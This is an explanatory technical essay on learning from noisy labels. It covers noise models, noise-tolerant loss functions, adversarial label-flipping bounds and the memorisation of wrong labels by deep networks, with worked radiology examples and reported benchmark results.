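In *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models*, Jabbari, Holte and Zilles found that, for a finite class and a finite set of possible input distributions, minimising disagreements works exactly when every function with a positive true risk has a higher disagreement rate than f. Massart noise satisfies this condition when H contains f. They also note that if two different target functions would lead the oracle to give labels with the same probabilities, no learning method can tell them apart, however many labels it has. This problem arises on any inputs where the oracle guesses at random, since its labels there carry no information about f. Tsybakov noise, which is less restrictive than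 Massart noise, lets the error rate come arbitrarily close to one half, but only on a suitably small share of the inputs.

### What the labels determine and what a computer can find

A sample may contain enough information to identify f even when no practical program can find it. This can happen with parity rules, whose answer depends on whether an odd number of the yes-or-no features in some subset are present. With 100 features there are 2¹⁰⁰ such rules, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of that number, so about 91,000 labels are enough for an error rate of up to 10 per cent and ε and δ of 0.05. If the labels had no errors, a computer could find the rule quickly by solving a set of linear equations. According to Diochnos, finding it efficiently when there are random errors remains a central open problem, and several cryptographic systems depend on its being hard.

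Minimising disagreements can be hard even when learning is easy. A monotone conjunction labels a case positive only if every feature on a certain list is present. Angluin and Laird proved that finding the list with the fewest disagreements on an arbitrary sample is NP-hard, so a fast method for it would give fast methods for a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof is a reduction from the problem of choosing a few points in a network so that every link touches one of them. But a learner does not need the list with the fewest disagreements. A feature that is often absent from truly positive cases cannot be on the true list, and averages over a large sample reveal such features despite the wrong labels. Removing them leaves a rule with low true risk, although it may not have the fewest disagreements.

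Halfspaces lie between these cases. A halfspace adds up weighted features and outputs "yes" if the total passes a threshold, as a single artificial neuron does. Efficient methods for learning halfspaces from labels with a constant error rate date from the 1990s, but nobody knew until 2019 whether any existed for Massart noise. Chandrasekaran, Kontonis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Noisy Halfspaces with a Margin*, explain that this difficulty is surprising because a Massart oracle gives more correct labels, and so more information about f, than an oracle that errs at the rate q_max everywhere. Yet methods that rely on every label being equally trustworthy fail when the error rates vary.

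The efficient methods also have weaker guarantees than the labels would allow. They guarantee a disagreement rate of at most q_max + ε, although f's own rate is only the average of q(x). If a radiologist mislabels 1 per cent of the easiest 95 per cent of scans and 40 per cent of the rest, f has a disagreement rate of about 3 per cent, but the guarantee is only about 40 per cent. A model could meet that guarantee and still be wrong on about 42 per cent of scans. The guarantee covers the worst case, and a method may do much better on real data. But Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite strong evidence that no efficient method can guarantee more if it uses the data only through averages, as most known methods do.

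Computationally efficient algorithms also need more labels. Diakonikolas and Zarifis (2025), in *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, consider classes separated by an empty margin of width γ. With unlimited computing time, about 1/(γ²ε) labels suffice. Their efficient algorithm needs about 1/(γ²ε²), which is close to the minimum that such algorithms are thought to need. At ε = 0.01, that is roughly 100 times as many labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. A different algorithm by Chandrasekaran and colleagues needs a number of the same order, as do the best efficient methods for constant-rate errors.

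A small change to the problem can greatly increase the computing time. *Testable Learning of General Halfspaces under Massart Noise* (2026) describes this for d features that follow a bell-shaped Gaussian distribution. If the boundary passes through the centre of the distribution, the time grows as a fixed power of d and 1/ε. If the boundary may lie anywhere, the time grows as d raised to a power proportional to log(1/ε), and a matching lower bound applies to methods that use only averages.

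### Mean, median and most common answer

Training rarely minimises the error rate directly, because small changes to a network's weights usually leave the error rate unchanged. It minimises a smoother loss instead, and when the oracle is inconsistent, the best answer depends on which loss is used.

Suppose a nodule is 10 mm across, and the radiologist records 10 in 70 per cent of readings but overlooks it and records 0 in the other 30 per cent. If a model predicts c, its expected squared error is 0.7(10 − c)² + 0.3c², which is smallest at c = 7, the mean of her answers. Its expected absolute error is 0.7(10 − c) + 0.3c = 7 − 0.4c for any c between 0 and 10, which is smallest at c = 10, the median. The expected 0–1 loss, which is the probability that the prediction differs from her answer, is smallest at her most common answer, the mode, which is also 10.

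| Loss | Expected loss at 7 | Expected loss at 10 | Best prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 21 | 30 | 7 (mean) |
| Absolute error | 4.2 | 3 | 10 (median) |
| 0–1 loss | 1 | 0.3 | 10 (mode) |

The model would output a diameter that the radiologist never recorded if it were trained with squared error, but it would output the correct diameter if it were trained on the same labels with either of the other losses.

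The mean is not always the worst choice. If her readings scattered evenly around the truth, with 10 the most common, the mean, median and mode would be the same. But if 40 per cent of her readings were 10, 35 per cent were 6 and 25 per cent were 0, the mean would be 6.1, the median 6 and the mode 10. The correct diameter could be any of these or none, so choosing a loss amounts to assuming something about how the oracle errs.

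The choice of loss matters less for classification than this example suggests. Neural networks are usually trained with cross-entropy, −log u, where u is the probability the model gives the label in the data. Like squared error, cross-entropy is smallest when the model reproduces the frequencies of the oracle's labels, whereas absolute error is smallest when the model gives the most common label a probability of 1. Picking the more probable class gives the same answer either way, so all these losses recover f under Massart noise, given unlimited labels and a rich enough hypothesis class.

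With limited data or a limited class of functions, learning the oracle's labels and learning the true function can lead to different classifiers. According to Ghosh and colleagues, earlier work on two-class problems had shown that minimising the 0–1 loss tolerates label errors that occur at a constant rate. Most standard convex losses do not, though their bowl shape makes them easier to minimise.

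### Losses that tolerate random errors

Ghosh and colleagues gave a simple condition under which a loss for any number of classes keeps the tolerance of the 0–1 loss. Let L(u, k) be the loss when the model gives the K classes the probabilities u and the label is k. The loss is symmetric if its sum over all possible labels is the same constant C for every prediction:

L(u, 1) + L(u, 2) + … + L(u, K) = C

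Suppose the oracle gives the correct label t with probability 1 − η and each of the wrong labels with probability η/(K − 1). The losses on the wrong labels add up to C − L(u, t), so the expected loss on the oracle's label is

(1 − η) L(u, t) + η (C − L(u, t))/(K − 1) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) L(u, t)

This is again a constant plus a multiple of the loss on the correct label. With two classes and the 0–1 loss, C is 1, and averaging over the inputs gives back the equation for dis(h). The multiplier is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K. With ten classes, it stays positive even if the oracle is wrong almost 90 per cent of the time, because the correct label is still more common than any particular wrong one. If the error rate varies between inputs, Ghosh and colleagues' guarantee also requires some available model to have zero loss on the correct labels, which serves the same purpose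 as requiring H to contain f.

Absolute error meets the condition. Its value for label k is the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and an answer that gives k a probability of 1. This equals 2(1 − u_k), where u_k is the model's probability for k. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the total over all K labels is always 2K − 2. Cross-entropy does not meet the condition because its total changes with the model's probabilities. With two classes, the total is 1.39 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, but 4.62 for 0.99 and 0.01. Cross-entropy also grows without limit as the label's probability approaches zero, so a few wrong labels can dominate training when the model is confident in the correct answers.

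With absolute error, however, a network learns slowly from labels to which it assigns low probability. A network computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If the label currently has probability u, a small increase in its score reduces cross-entropy at a rate of 1 − u and absolute error at a rate of 2u(1 − u). At the start of training with 100 classes, u is about 0.01, so the rates are 0.99 and 0.02. Nearly all the correct labels have low probability at that stage, so the network learns slowly from them too.

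Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) showed that absolute error can perform poorly with deep networks and large datasets. As a compromise, they proposed the loss (1 − u^q)/q, which approaches cross-entropy as q approaches 0 and is proportional to absolute error at q = 1. Other symmetric losses have a similar problem, including one that divides cross-entropy by its total over all labels. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, trained networks with this loss on the CIFAR-10 photographs. With correct labels, the networks reached 75.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 90.4 per cent for cross-entropy. With 40 per cent of the labels wrong at random, they reached 69.5 per cent, compared with 58.1 per cent for cross-entropy.

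### Keeping the tolerance without the cost

Researchers have recently tried to keep the tolerance while making training easier. *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) relaxes the condition, requiring only that the best prediction put all its probability on the most common label, as it does for the 0–1 loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Variation-Bounded Loss for Noise-Tolerant Learning*, found an easy way to check this. They divide the steepest slope of the loss, as u goes from 0 to 1, by the shallowest. This ratio is 1 for absolute error and infinite for cross-entropy. If it is no larger than the most common label's frequency divided by a rarer label's, moving probability from the rarer label to the most common one never increases the expected loss. With ten classes and 80 per cent of labels wrong at random, the correct label has a frequency of 0.2 and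 each wrong one about 0.089, so any loss with a ratio up to 2.25 passes.

Wang and colleagues then changed cross-entropy to −log(u + a), which has a ratio of (1 + a)/a. The constant a stops the slope from growing without limit when u is near zero. With 40 per cent random errors, this change alone raised accuracy from 58.5 to 87.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, and from 38.0 to 60.4 per cent on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

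They also tested a combination of the new loss with the symmetric version of cross-entropy, on random errors and on the human errors that Wei and colleagues had collected. All four sets of training labels in this comparison are about 40 per cent wrong, and the figures are accuracies on correct labels:

| Training labels | Cross-entropy | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 58.5% | 87.7% |
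| CIFAR-10, human errors | 62.0% | 81.3% |
| CIFAR-100, random errors | 38.0% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-100, human errors | 49.3% | 57.4% |

The combined loss helps in every case, but on CIFAR-100 it gains 27 percentage points with random errors and only 8 with human ones. This fits the theory, since people's mistakes on those images are often concentrated on one wrong class, and a loss designed to recover the most common label cannot correct a mistake when that mistake is the most common label. The accuracies were measured at the end of training, when networks have had time to memorise wrong labels, so the gains partly reflect slower memorisation. Hu and Ma found that networks trained with two earlier robust losses also stopped improving or got worse late in training under several kinds of error.

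Another approach makes an existing loss symmetric. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère, 2026) subtracts the average loss over all labels from the loss on the given label. The result sums to zero over all labels, so it is symmetric. One of the two constructions in Hu and Ma's paper subtracts the average over only the other labels. With the setting that makes it symmetric, it gives the same loss multiplied by K/(K − 1).

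Applying the subtraction to cross-entropy leaves the average of the network's raw scores minus the score of the given label. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove that this is essentially the only convex symmetric loss among those that treat all classes alike and never increase with the label's score. Its slope is the same at every score, so its push on the network doesn't fade, as absolute error's does, when the network finds a label improbable. However, the loss has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing it by making the scores ever larger, unless something else restrains them. A simple remedy in the same paper is to rescale each set of scores to a fixed length before computing the loss. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also mix the unscaled loss with absolute error, using an adjustable weight. The mixture is still symmetric, and the weight controls how much the push fades for improbable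 labels.

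## When does fitting the oracle's labels lead away from the true function?

The guarantees in the previous section assume that each input has one correct label and that the oracle gives that label more often than any other. They also assume that the learner measures error by counting its disagreements with the oracle, or that its hypothesis class is rich enough for a smoother loss to lead to the same answer. Finally, they assume that inputs are drawn honestly and that the oracle's mistakes fall on them at random. Real data often break these conditions. If one fails, extra labels can bring a model closer to the oracle without bringing it closer to the true function.

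### When the truth itself is uncertain

Suppose a model sees only a shrunken picture x of each nodule, and malignant and benign nodules can produce the same picture. Then no single label is correct for every nodule with that picture. The most accurate rule, which gives each picture its more probable true label, replaces the target function. It labels x "malignant" when p(x), the share of nodules with picture x that are malignant, is above one half.

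The radiologist sees the full scan. She misses a share r₁ of the malignant nodules and raises a false alarm on a share r₀ of the benign ones, and neither rate depends on the picture. The share of nodules with picture x that she labels malignant is

p̃(x) = (1 − r₁) p(x) + r₀ (1 − p(x)) = r₀ + (1 − r₁ − r₀) p(x)

A model that fits her labels answers "malignant" when p̃(x) is above one half. As long as r₁ + r₀ is below 1, this happens when

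p(x) > (1/2 − r₀) / (1 − r₁ − r₀)

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues derived this threshold in *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013). If the two error rates are equal, the threshold stays at one half. If the radiologist misses 40 per cent of cancers and never raises a false alarm, it rises to 0.5/0.6, or about 83 per cent. If 70 per cent of the nodules that look a certain way are malignant, the model therefore answers "benign" and is wrong about 70 per cent of them, whereas answering "malignant" would be wrong about 30 per cent.

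The model can miss far more cancers than the radiologist did. Suppose p(x) is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best rule for these pictures finds 75 per cent of the cancers and is wrong on 25 per cent of all nodules. The radiologist finds 60 per cent of the cancers, but a model trained on an unlimited supply of her labels finds only 31 per cent and is wrong on 36 per cent of all nodules. If she missed half the cancers, the threshold on p(x) would reach 1 and the model would never answer "malignant". If the model instead saw the full scans and could tell malignant nodules from benign ones with certainty, her 40 per cent miss rate would do no lasting harm, because it is below one half.

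The labels preserve the order of the pictures, since p̃(x) rises with p(x). *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021) points out that a learner can get an optimal scoring function directly from such labels, and that the only difficulty is choosing the threshold. Substituting p(x) = 1/2 into the formula for p̃(x) gives the right threshold, (1 − r₁ + r₀)/2. For this radiologist, the model should answer "malignant" whenever it estimates a probability above 30 per cent that she would.

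Natarajan and colleagues build the same correction into training. Each failure to match a "malignant" label counts 0.7, and each failure to match a "benign" label counts 0.3. The expected total is then a constant plus (1 − r₁ − r₀)/2 times the true risk, so it ranks all models in order of true risk. Their other method changes the loss. If L(malignant) and L(benign) are a model's losses on the two labels, the new loss for a "malignant" label is (L(malignant) − 0.4 L(benign))/0.6, and the loss for a "benign" label is still L(benign). A truly malignant nodule is labelled "malignant" 60 per cent of the time and "benign" 40 per cent of the time, so its expected loss is exactly L(malignant). Dividing by 0.6 magnifies chance fluctuations, so the method needs more labels.

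Both corrections require the error rates, which usually cannot be worked out from the labels alone. If the radiologist labels 42 per cent of a group of nodules malignant, the true share may be 70 per cent if she misses many, or 42 per cent if she misses none. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that, in most problems of this kind, the labels do not determine the best rule. Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026), in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*, therefore estimate the rates from a small set of chest X-rays that experts have checked, and apply them to a much larger set with unreliable labels. They allow both rates to vary with the image, in which case the correct threshold varies too.

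*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) identifies which of the oracle's errors are harmless. If every input has one correct label, the oracle only has to give that label more often than any other. But if the truth may be uncertain to any degree, the oracle's errors preserve the best answer in every case only if, at each input, all classes have the same error rate and the errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. Even a careful radiologist does not meet this condition if her rate of missed cancers is higher than her rate of false alarms.

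### Where the most common label is wrong

Even when each input has a correct label, the oracle may usually give a different one, as the radiologist does on faint scans. Zhu and colleagues measure how much the oracle's labels reveal about each input with a quantity they call relative signal strength. Let p_j(x) be the true probability of class j and p̃_j(x) the probability that the oracle gives label j. Then

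signal(x) = the minimum over j of (max p̃(x) − p̃_j(x)) / (max p(x) − p_j(x))

where "max" is the largest probability of any class and 0/0 counts as infinite. The numerator is the lead of the oracle's favourite label over label j, and the denominator is the lead of the most probable true class over class j.

In one of the paper's examples, the true class is certainly the second of three, and the oracle gives the three labels with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The ratio is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3 for the first class and (0.6 − 0.1)/1 = 0.5 for the third, so the signal is the smaller value, 0.3. If the oracle always gave the third label, the ratio for that class would be 0/1 and the signal would be zero. In general, the signal is zero wherever the label the oracle is most likely to give is not among the most probable true labels.

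When there are two classes and the true label is certain, the signal is 1 − 2q(x) if the radiologist's error rate q(x) is below one half, and zero otherwise. In the previous section, 1 − 2q(x) determined how much each of a model's mistakes adds to its disagreement rate. For the radiologist who errs on 5 per cent of clear scans and 70 per cent of faint ones, the signal is 0.9 on clear scans and zero on faint ones.

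An oracle can have a higher signal than another even if its probabilities are a worse overall match to the true ones. Suppose the true probabilities of three classes are 0.05, 0.7 and 0.25. One oracle gives 0.25, 0.7 and 0.05, and another gives 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. By the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the second oracle is more than ten times closer to the truth. But the first has a slightly higher signal, 0.69 compared with 0.67, because it puts the correct class further ahead of the other two.

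The signal leads to a bound on true risk. Let b be the Bayes classifier of the oracle's labels, as before. For any model h and any positive number κ,

risk(h) − lowest possible risk ≤ Pr[signal(x) ≤ κ] + (dis(h) − dis(b)) / κ

Where the signal is above κ, a bad answer adds less to the true risk than 1/κ times what it adds to the disagreement rate. Elsewhere it adds at most 1. For the faint-scan radiologist, if κ is just below 0.9, only the faint scans have a signal of κ or less. They make up 10 per cent of all scans, so the true risk is at most 10 per cent plus roughly (dis(h) − 7.5%)/0.9. The fine model had a disagreement rate of 7.5 per cent, which makes the second term zero, and its true risk of 10 per cent equals the limit.

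Now let w be the share of inputs with a signal of κ or less, and suppose a learner minimises disagreements on m labels without any allowance for errors. If its hypothesis class contains b, Zhu and colleagues show that its expected excess risk is at most about

w + (1/κ) √(V/m)

apart from constants and logarithms. V is the Natarajan dimension, which extends the VC dimension to more than two classes. The second term shrinks as labels accumulate. Cutting the signal from 0.9 to 0.3 triples it, and the learner then needs nine times as many labels to compensate. The first term does not depend on m at all.

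No learner can avoid such a floor in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues prove this with a type of input that makes up a share w of the total and that the oracle always labels 1. The data would look the same whichever of the K classes was the true one. If each class is equally likely, any answer is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K. The excess risk of even the best learner is therefore at least w(K − 1)/K, plus a term that shrinks in proportion to (1/κ)/√m.

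Comparing the two bounds shows why ignoring the oracle's errors is nearly optimal. A learner that trusts the oracle may be wrong on the whole share w. A learner that distrusts the oracle on that share has to choose another answer, and the labels do not indicate which. Random guessing would be wrong on 90 per cent of w with ten classes, or on half of w with two, but the learner would first have to know which inputs to guess on.

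The result applies to learners that know nothing else about the oracle. In the example of the missed cancers, pictures with p(x) between 50 and 83 per cent have a signal of zero, so under the theorem, errors on them are unavoidable. A learner that knows r₁ and r₀ avoids these errors by moving the threshold. The upper bound also assumes that the model can express b. The coarse model in the faint-scan example made no errors even though it could not express b.

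The floor can be smaller than w if the signal is weak but positive on many inputs, because a learner with enough labels will get those inputs right. Zhu and colleagues show that the floor then falls to the share of inputs where the signal is exactly zero, though learning is slower. If the share of inputs with a positive signal below κ is proportional to κ, the remaining term shrinks as m^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many labels.

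With uniform random errors and ten classes, the signal should stay positive until 90 per cent of the labels are wrong, then vanish for every input at once. Zhu and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a small network on handwritten digits from MNIST. Its accuracy was 98 per cent when half the labels were wrong, 85 per cent when 85 per cent were wrong, and 9 per cent when 90 per cent were wrong. When 95 per cent were wrong, accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent because the correct digit was the least common label and the network learned not to predict it.

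They also tested the strategy on human errors, using the CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N labels that Wei and colleagues collected from crowd workers. One set, called "worst", uses a wrong answer whenever any of the three workers gave one. They passed each photograph through DINOv2, a large network trained to describe images without using labels, and fitted a linear classifier to the output as if every label were correct. For comparison, they tried weaker descriptions of the images and quoted published results for ProMix, which tries to pick out the correctly labelled images.

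| Method | CIFAR-10N, majority vote (9% wrong) | CIFAR-10N, worst labels (40% wrong) | CIFAR-100N (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on DINOv2 features | 98.7% | 95.7% | 83.2% |
| Linear classifier on features learned from unlabelled CIFAR images | 91.8% | 87.8% | 58.0% |
| Linear classifier on raw pixels | 40.7% | 38.4% | 16.6% |
| ProMix | 97.7% | 96.3% | 73.8% |

The DINOv2 classifier beat ProMix on two of these three sets of labels. A year later, the combined loss of Wang and colleagues reached 81.3 per cent accuracy on the worst labels and 57.4 per cent on CIFAR-100N, well below both the DINOv2 classifier and ProMix. But much of the classifier's advantage comes from DINOv2, which had already been trained on a vast number of other images. With features learned from CIFAR images alone, the same linear classifier scored below ProMix on every set. The experiment is therefore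 better evidence that these errors do little harm to a simple classifier than that ignoring errors works better than correcting them.

With correct labels, the DINOv2 classifier reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 92.9 per cent on CIFAR-100. The worst CIFAR-10 labels therefore lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 percentage points, even though 40 per cent of them were wrong. A similar share of errors lowered it by almost 10 points on CIFAR-100N, where workers' mistakes more often concentrate on a single wrong class. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the worst labels carry no signal on at most about 4 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images. That fits the loss of 3.5 points, but it is hardly independent confirmation, because they made the estimate by comparing classifiers trained on the correct and the faulty labels.

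The classifier's simplicity also matters. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted the features of a smaller version of DINOv2 to fit the labels, accuracy rose from 96.1 to 98.2 per cent with correct labels but fell from 91.1 to 67.4 per cent with the worst labels.

### When a convex loss meets a limited class

Flipping every label at the same rate is the mildest kind of error in the theory, because the disagreement rate then ranks models exactly as the true risk does. Such flips can still lead a learner that minimises a smoother loss away from the true function. Long and Servedio (2021) restate their 2010 theorem on this in *The perils of being unhinged*. It covers every smooth convex loss that approaches zero, without ever increasing, as the score of the correct answer grows, including two-class cross-entropy. For any such loss and any flip rate between zero and one half, there is a set of three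 points that some linear rule classifies perfectly with a margin, but the linear rule with the lowest expected loss on the flipped labels is wrong half the time.

This can happen with cross-entropy, as the following example shows. A model scores a nodule by adding two weighted measurements and answers "malignant" if the score is positive. Malignant nodules come in the three kinds below, whose names come from a larger version of the problem. Benign nodules have the same measurements with the signs reversed. A rule that uses only the first measurement is always right. The last column gives the scores that minimise expected cross-entropy when 10 per cent of the labels are flipped at random.

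| Malignant nodules | Share | First measurement | Second measurement | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 2.46 |
| Pullers | 1/4 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.98 |
| Penalisers | 1/2 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.14 |

The trained model gives the measurements weights of about 2.46 and 9.3 and misclassifies every penaliser. This would not happen with correct labels, because multiplying the weights of a perfect rule by a large number brings every loss close to zero. With flipped labels, a nodule with score z has an expected loss of 0.9 ln(1 + e^(−z)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^z), which is lowest at z = ln 9, or about 2.2. At that score the model gives "malignant" a probability of 90 per cent, which matches the labels. Raising the score further adds more loss on the flipped labels than it removes on the correct ones.

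A first weight of 2.2 gives the large-margin nodules their ideal score but gives the other two kinds a score of only 0.04. Raising it further would reduce the loss on those two kinds only slightly, and would soon increase the loss on the large-margin nodules by more. Each unit of the second weight adds 0.1 to the pullers' scores and subtracts only 0.02 from the penalisers'. Although there are twice as many penalisers, raising the second weight therefore lowers the average loss until the penalisers' scores are below zero. The trained model's average loss is 0.561, while every rule that classifies all the nodules correctly has an average loss of at least 0.574.

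This is consistent with the ranking result, which is about the 0–1 loss. The perfect rule disagrees with 10 per cent of the labels after the flips, and the trained model disagrees with 50 per cent, so a learner that minimized disagreements would choose the perfect rule. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) attributes the failure to the learning algorithm, since a classifier that was good before the flips is still good afterwards.

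Long and Servedio wanted to explain why AdaBoost performs poorly on noisy data. AdaBoost is a popular boosting method, which builds a classifier by adding up many weak rules, and it minimises a convex loss. *Boosting in the presence of outliers* (2015) describes their larger test problem, in which each case has 21 features and a label, all either +1 or −1. In a quarter of cases, all 21 features match the label. In another quarter, the first 11 match and the last 10 do not. In the remaining half, five of the first 11 match and six of the last 10. At least 11 features always match, so a simple majority vote is never wrong. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) observes that majority vote is still the best rule after labels are flipped at random, but its average loss becomes very large and a worse classifier has the lowest loss. Mislabelled cases of the first two kinds strongly influence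 training, while each case of the third kind has little influence.

The failure requires both the convex loss and the limited class. If the model in the table could also use the sign of the first measurement as a feature, it could give all malignant nodules a score of 2.2 and all benign ones −2.2, and minimizing the same cross-entropy would produce the perfect rule. Some later papers omit the limited class when they summarize the theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects these papers' summaries. One specifies a linear class of functions, but others state only that no convex loss of this type withstands random errors.

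One proposed way around the theorem is the "unhinged" loss, 1 − z, where z is now the score in favour of the given label. This is the two-class form of the linear loss that Lemire Paquin and colleagues singled out. The theorem does not apply to it because the loss has no lower bound. If the learner also limits the size of the weights, random flips do not change which linear rule has the lowest expected loss. In the example above, that rule classifies every nodule correctly.

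But a rule that label flips leave unchanged may have been bad to begin with. Minimising the unhinged loss points the weights towards the average of the inputs, after reversing the sign of every input with a negative label. Long and Servedio give another three-point example in which a perfect linear rule exists, yet this average misclassifies half of the cases even with correct labels. They add that the loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so the example shows the limits of the guarantee more than it predicts how the loss will perform.

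### When an adversary chooses the errors

So far, the oracle has labelled honestly drawn inputs. In the malicious noise model, an adversary gets the chance, with probability η for each example, to replace both the scan and its label. Kearns and Li proved that no method can guarantee a true risk below ε for every distribution of inputs if η is ε/(1 + ε) or more. For a target risk of 5 per cent, the limit on η is about 4.8 per cent.

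Diochnos gives a short proof that needs only two kinds of scan, u and v. Let v make up a share ε of all scans, and u the rest. Suppose two possible target functions agree on u and disagree on v. A model that is wrong about v then has a true risk of at least ε, so the learner has to find out which function is the true one.

At every opportunity, the adversary gives the learner a scan of kind v with the wrong label. The learner therefore receives v with the correct label with probability (1 − η)ε and with the wrong label with probability η. When η = ε/(1 + ε), these probabilities are equal, and the data look exactly the same whichever function is true. A method that usually gets v right under one function must then get it wrong just as often under the other, even with unlimited data. An adversary with more opportunities can produce the same data by returning honest examples at the extra ones.

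This attack needs only 4.8 per cent of the examples because the adversary can aim all of them at a kind of scan that makes up 5 per cent of the total. If the adversary can change labels but not scans, and its opportunities still arise at random, it can reach only a share η of the v scans. With η at 40 per cent, at least about 60 per cent of the labels on v remain correct in a large sample, so the learner can identify the true function from the majority label. This is why the learner in Sloan's proof tolerates any η below one half, if its hypothesis class contains the target function.

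The random choice of examples protects that learner. Diochnos also considers an adversary that sees the whole sample and picks which labels to flip, up to a share B of them. In this example, each input is a list of yes-or-no features, all lists are equally likely, and the target function depends only on how many features are present. A learner that minimises disagreements therefore takes a majority vote among the examples with each count. The adversary selects counts that cover just under 2B of the inputs and flips slightly more than half of the labels at each count. With enough features and a large enough sample, the learner gets all of those inputs wrong, so flipping little more than 5 per cent of the labels produces a true risk of 10 per cent.

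No choice of flips could cause more error than this on the sample itself, for the same reason that the Bayes classifier for an oracle's labels has a true risk of at most twice the oracle's error rate.

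## What happens when a large network fits the wrong labels too?

Most of the guarantees so far concern a learner with unlimited labels, or one whose hypothesis class is small for the size of its sample. Such a learner can't reproduce every label, so it learns a general rule, and the oracle's random errors average out. A large neural network can reproduce every label. If a radiologist clicked the wrong box for one patient, the network can learn the rule behind her other labels and also memorize the wrong label for that patient's scan. Once it has fitted every training label, its empirical disagreement is zero, and it has copied her random errors as well as her systematic ones.

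### Fitting labels that mean nothing

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, so that there was no relation between images and labels to learn. They then trained several standard networks without adjusting their settings. A network called Inception, with about 1.65 million weights for 50,000 images, matched all the random labels. Its accuracy on new images was 9.78 per cent, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. When trained on the correct labels, the same network also matched all of them, but it scored 85.75 per cent on new images. Random labels lengthened training only by a small factor. On ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in a thousand classes, a larger network matched 95.2 per cent of the random labels.

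This undermines the usual argument that a low error on the sample implies a low error on new inputs. The argument requires emp(h) to be close to dis(h) for every function in the class, but the class evidently contains functions for which emp(h) is zero and dis(h) is 90 per cent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) considers the possible defence that training in effect chooses from a much simpler class. If it did, the networks should have failed to fit the random labels.

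Zhang and colleagues also showed that a two-layer network with only 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs that have d features each. For 50,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is about 103,000 weights. When they randomised only some of the labels, their networks still fitted every label, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks had evidently learned something from the correct labels while memorising the rest.

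### The rule first, then the exceptions

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues randomised between 20 and 80 per cent of the labels in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and tracked accuracy on separate images during training. Accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training labels, then declined as they fitted the wrong ones. The boundaries between classes also became more intricate during the decline, so a barely visible change to an image was more likely to change the network's answer.

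In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) tracked a network's predictions on mislabelled images during training. They flipped 40 per cent of CIFAR-10 labels at random. At first the network predicted the correct class for many of the mislabelled images, although it had never seen their correct labels. Later it switched to the wrong labels. They also proved that a simple linear classifier can go through the same two phases, and traced the cause to the way cross-entropy weights each example.

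Cross-entropy pulls the network's probability towards each label with a force equal to the distance between them. Suppose a radiologist flips 10 per cent of her labels at random, and the network so far gives every malignant nodule the same probability of being malignant, starting at 0.5. Every label then pulls equally hard, so the nine correct labels in ten outweigh the wrong one and the probability rises. At 0.9 the forces balance, because the nine correct labels each pull with a force of 0.1 and the wrong one pulls with a force of 0.9. From then on, the network can lower its loss only by telling individual nodules apart, and each wrong label pulls nine times as hard as a correct one. A network with enough features to single out each scan will go on to memorise the wrong labels.

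Networks often fit the correct labels before the wrong ones, but not always. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. At the start of training, the networks fitted the wrong answers slightly faster than the correct ones. Liu and Lu used all the training examples in every update instead of small batches, and they saw a similar order on MNIST digits with the same procedure. A developer who plans to stop training before the network memorises wrong labels can't assume that training will start with a clean phase.

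### Wrong labels on new inputs

When a large network memorises wrong labels, the errors can spread beyond the patients those labels came from. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) divided CIFAR-10 into animals and objects and labelled 30 per cent of the training cats "object", which made only 3 per cent of all labels wrong. The network fitted every label. On new images, it called roughly 30 per cent of cats objects, but its predictions for other animals were largely unaffected, even though no label had distinguished cats from dogs.

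The Bayes classifier of these labels would label every cat an animal, because 70 per cent of the cats have that label. The fitted network behaved more as if it drew a label at random for each cat, with the oracle's frequencies. In another test, Nakkiran and Bansal changed the labels of one class to those of another with probability p. The Bayes classifier would switch labels abruptly when p passed one half, but the network's rate of wrong answers rose roughly in step with p.

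A much simpler program that gives each new scan the label of the most similar training scan shows how this can happen. If the radiologist mislabels 10 per cent of such scans, the program copies a mistake about 10 per cent of the time. Nakkiran and Bansal proved a version of their conjecture for this nearest-neighbour rule, and they suspect that large networks are local in a similar way.

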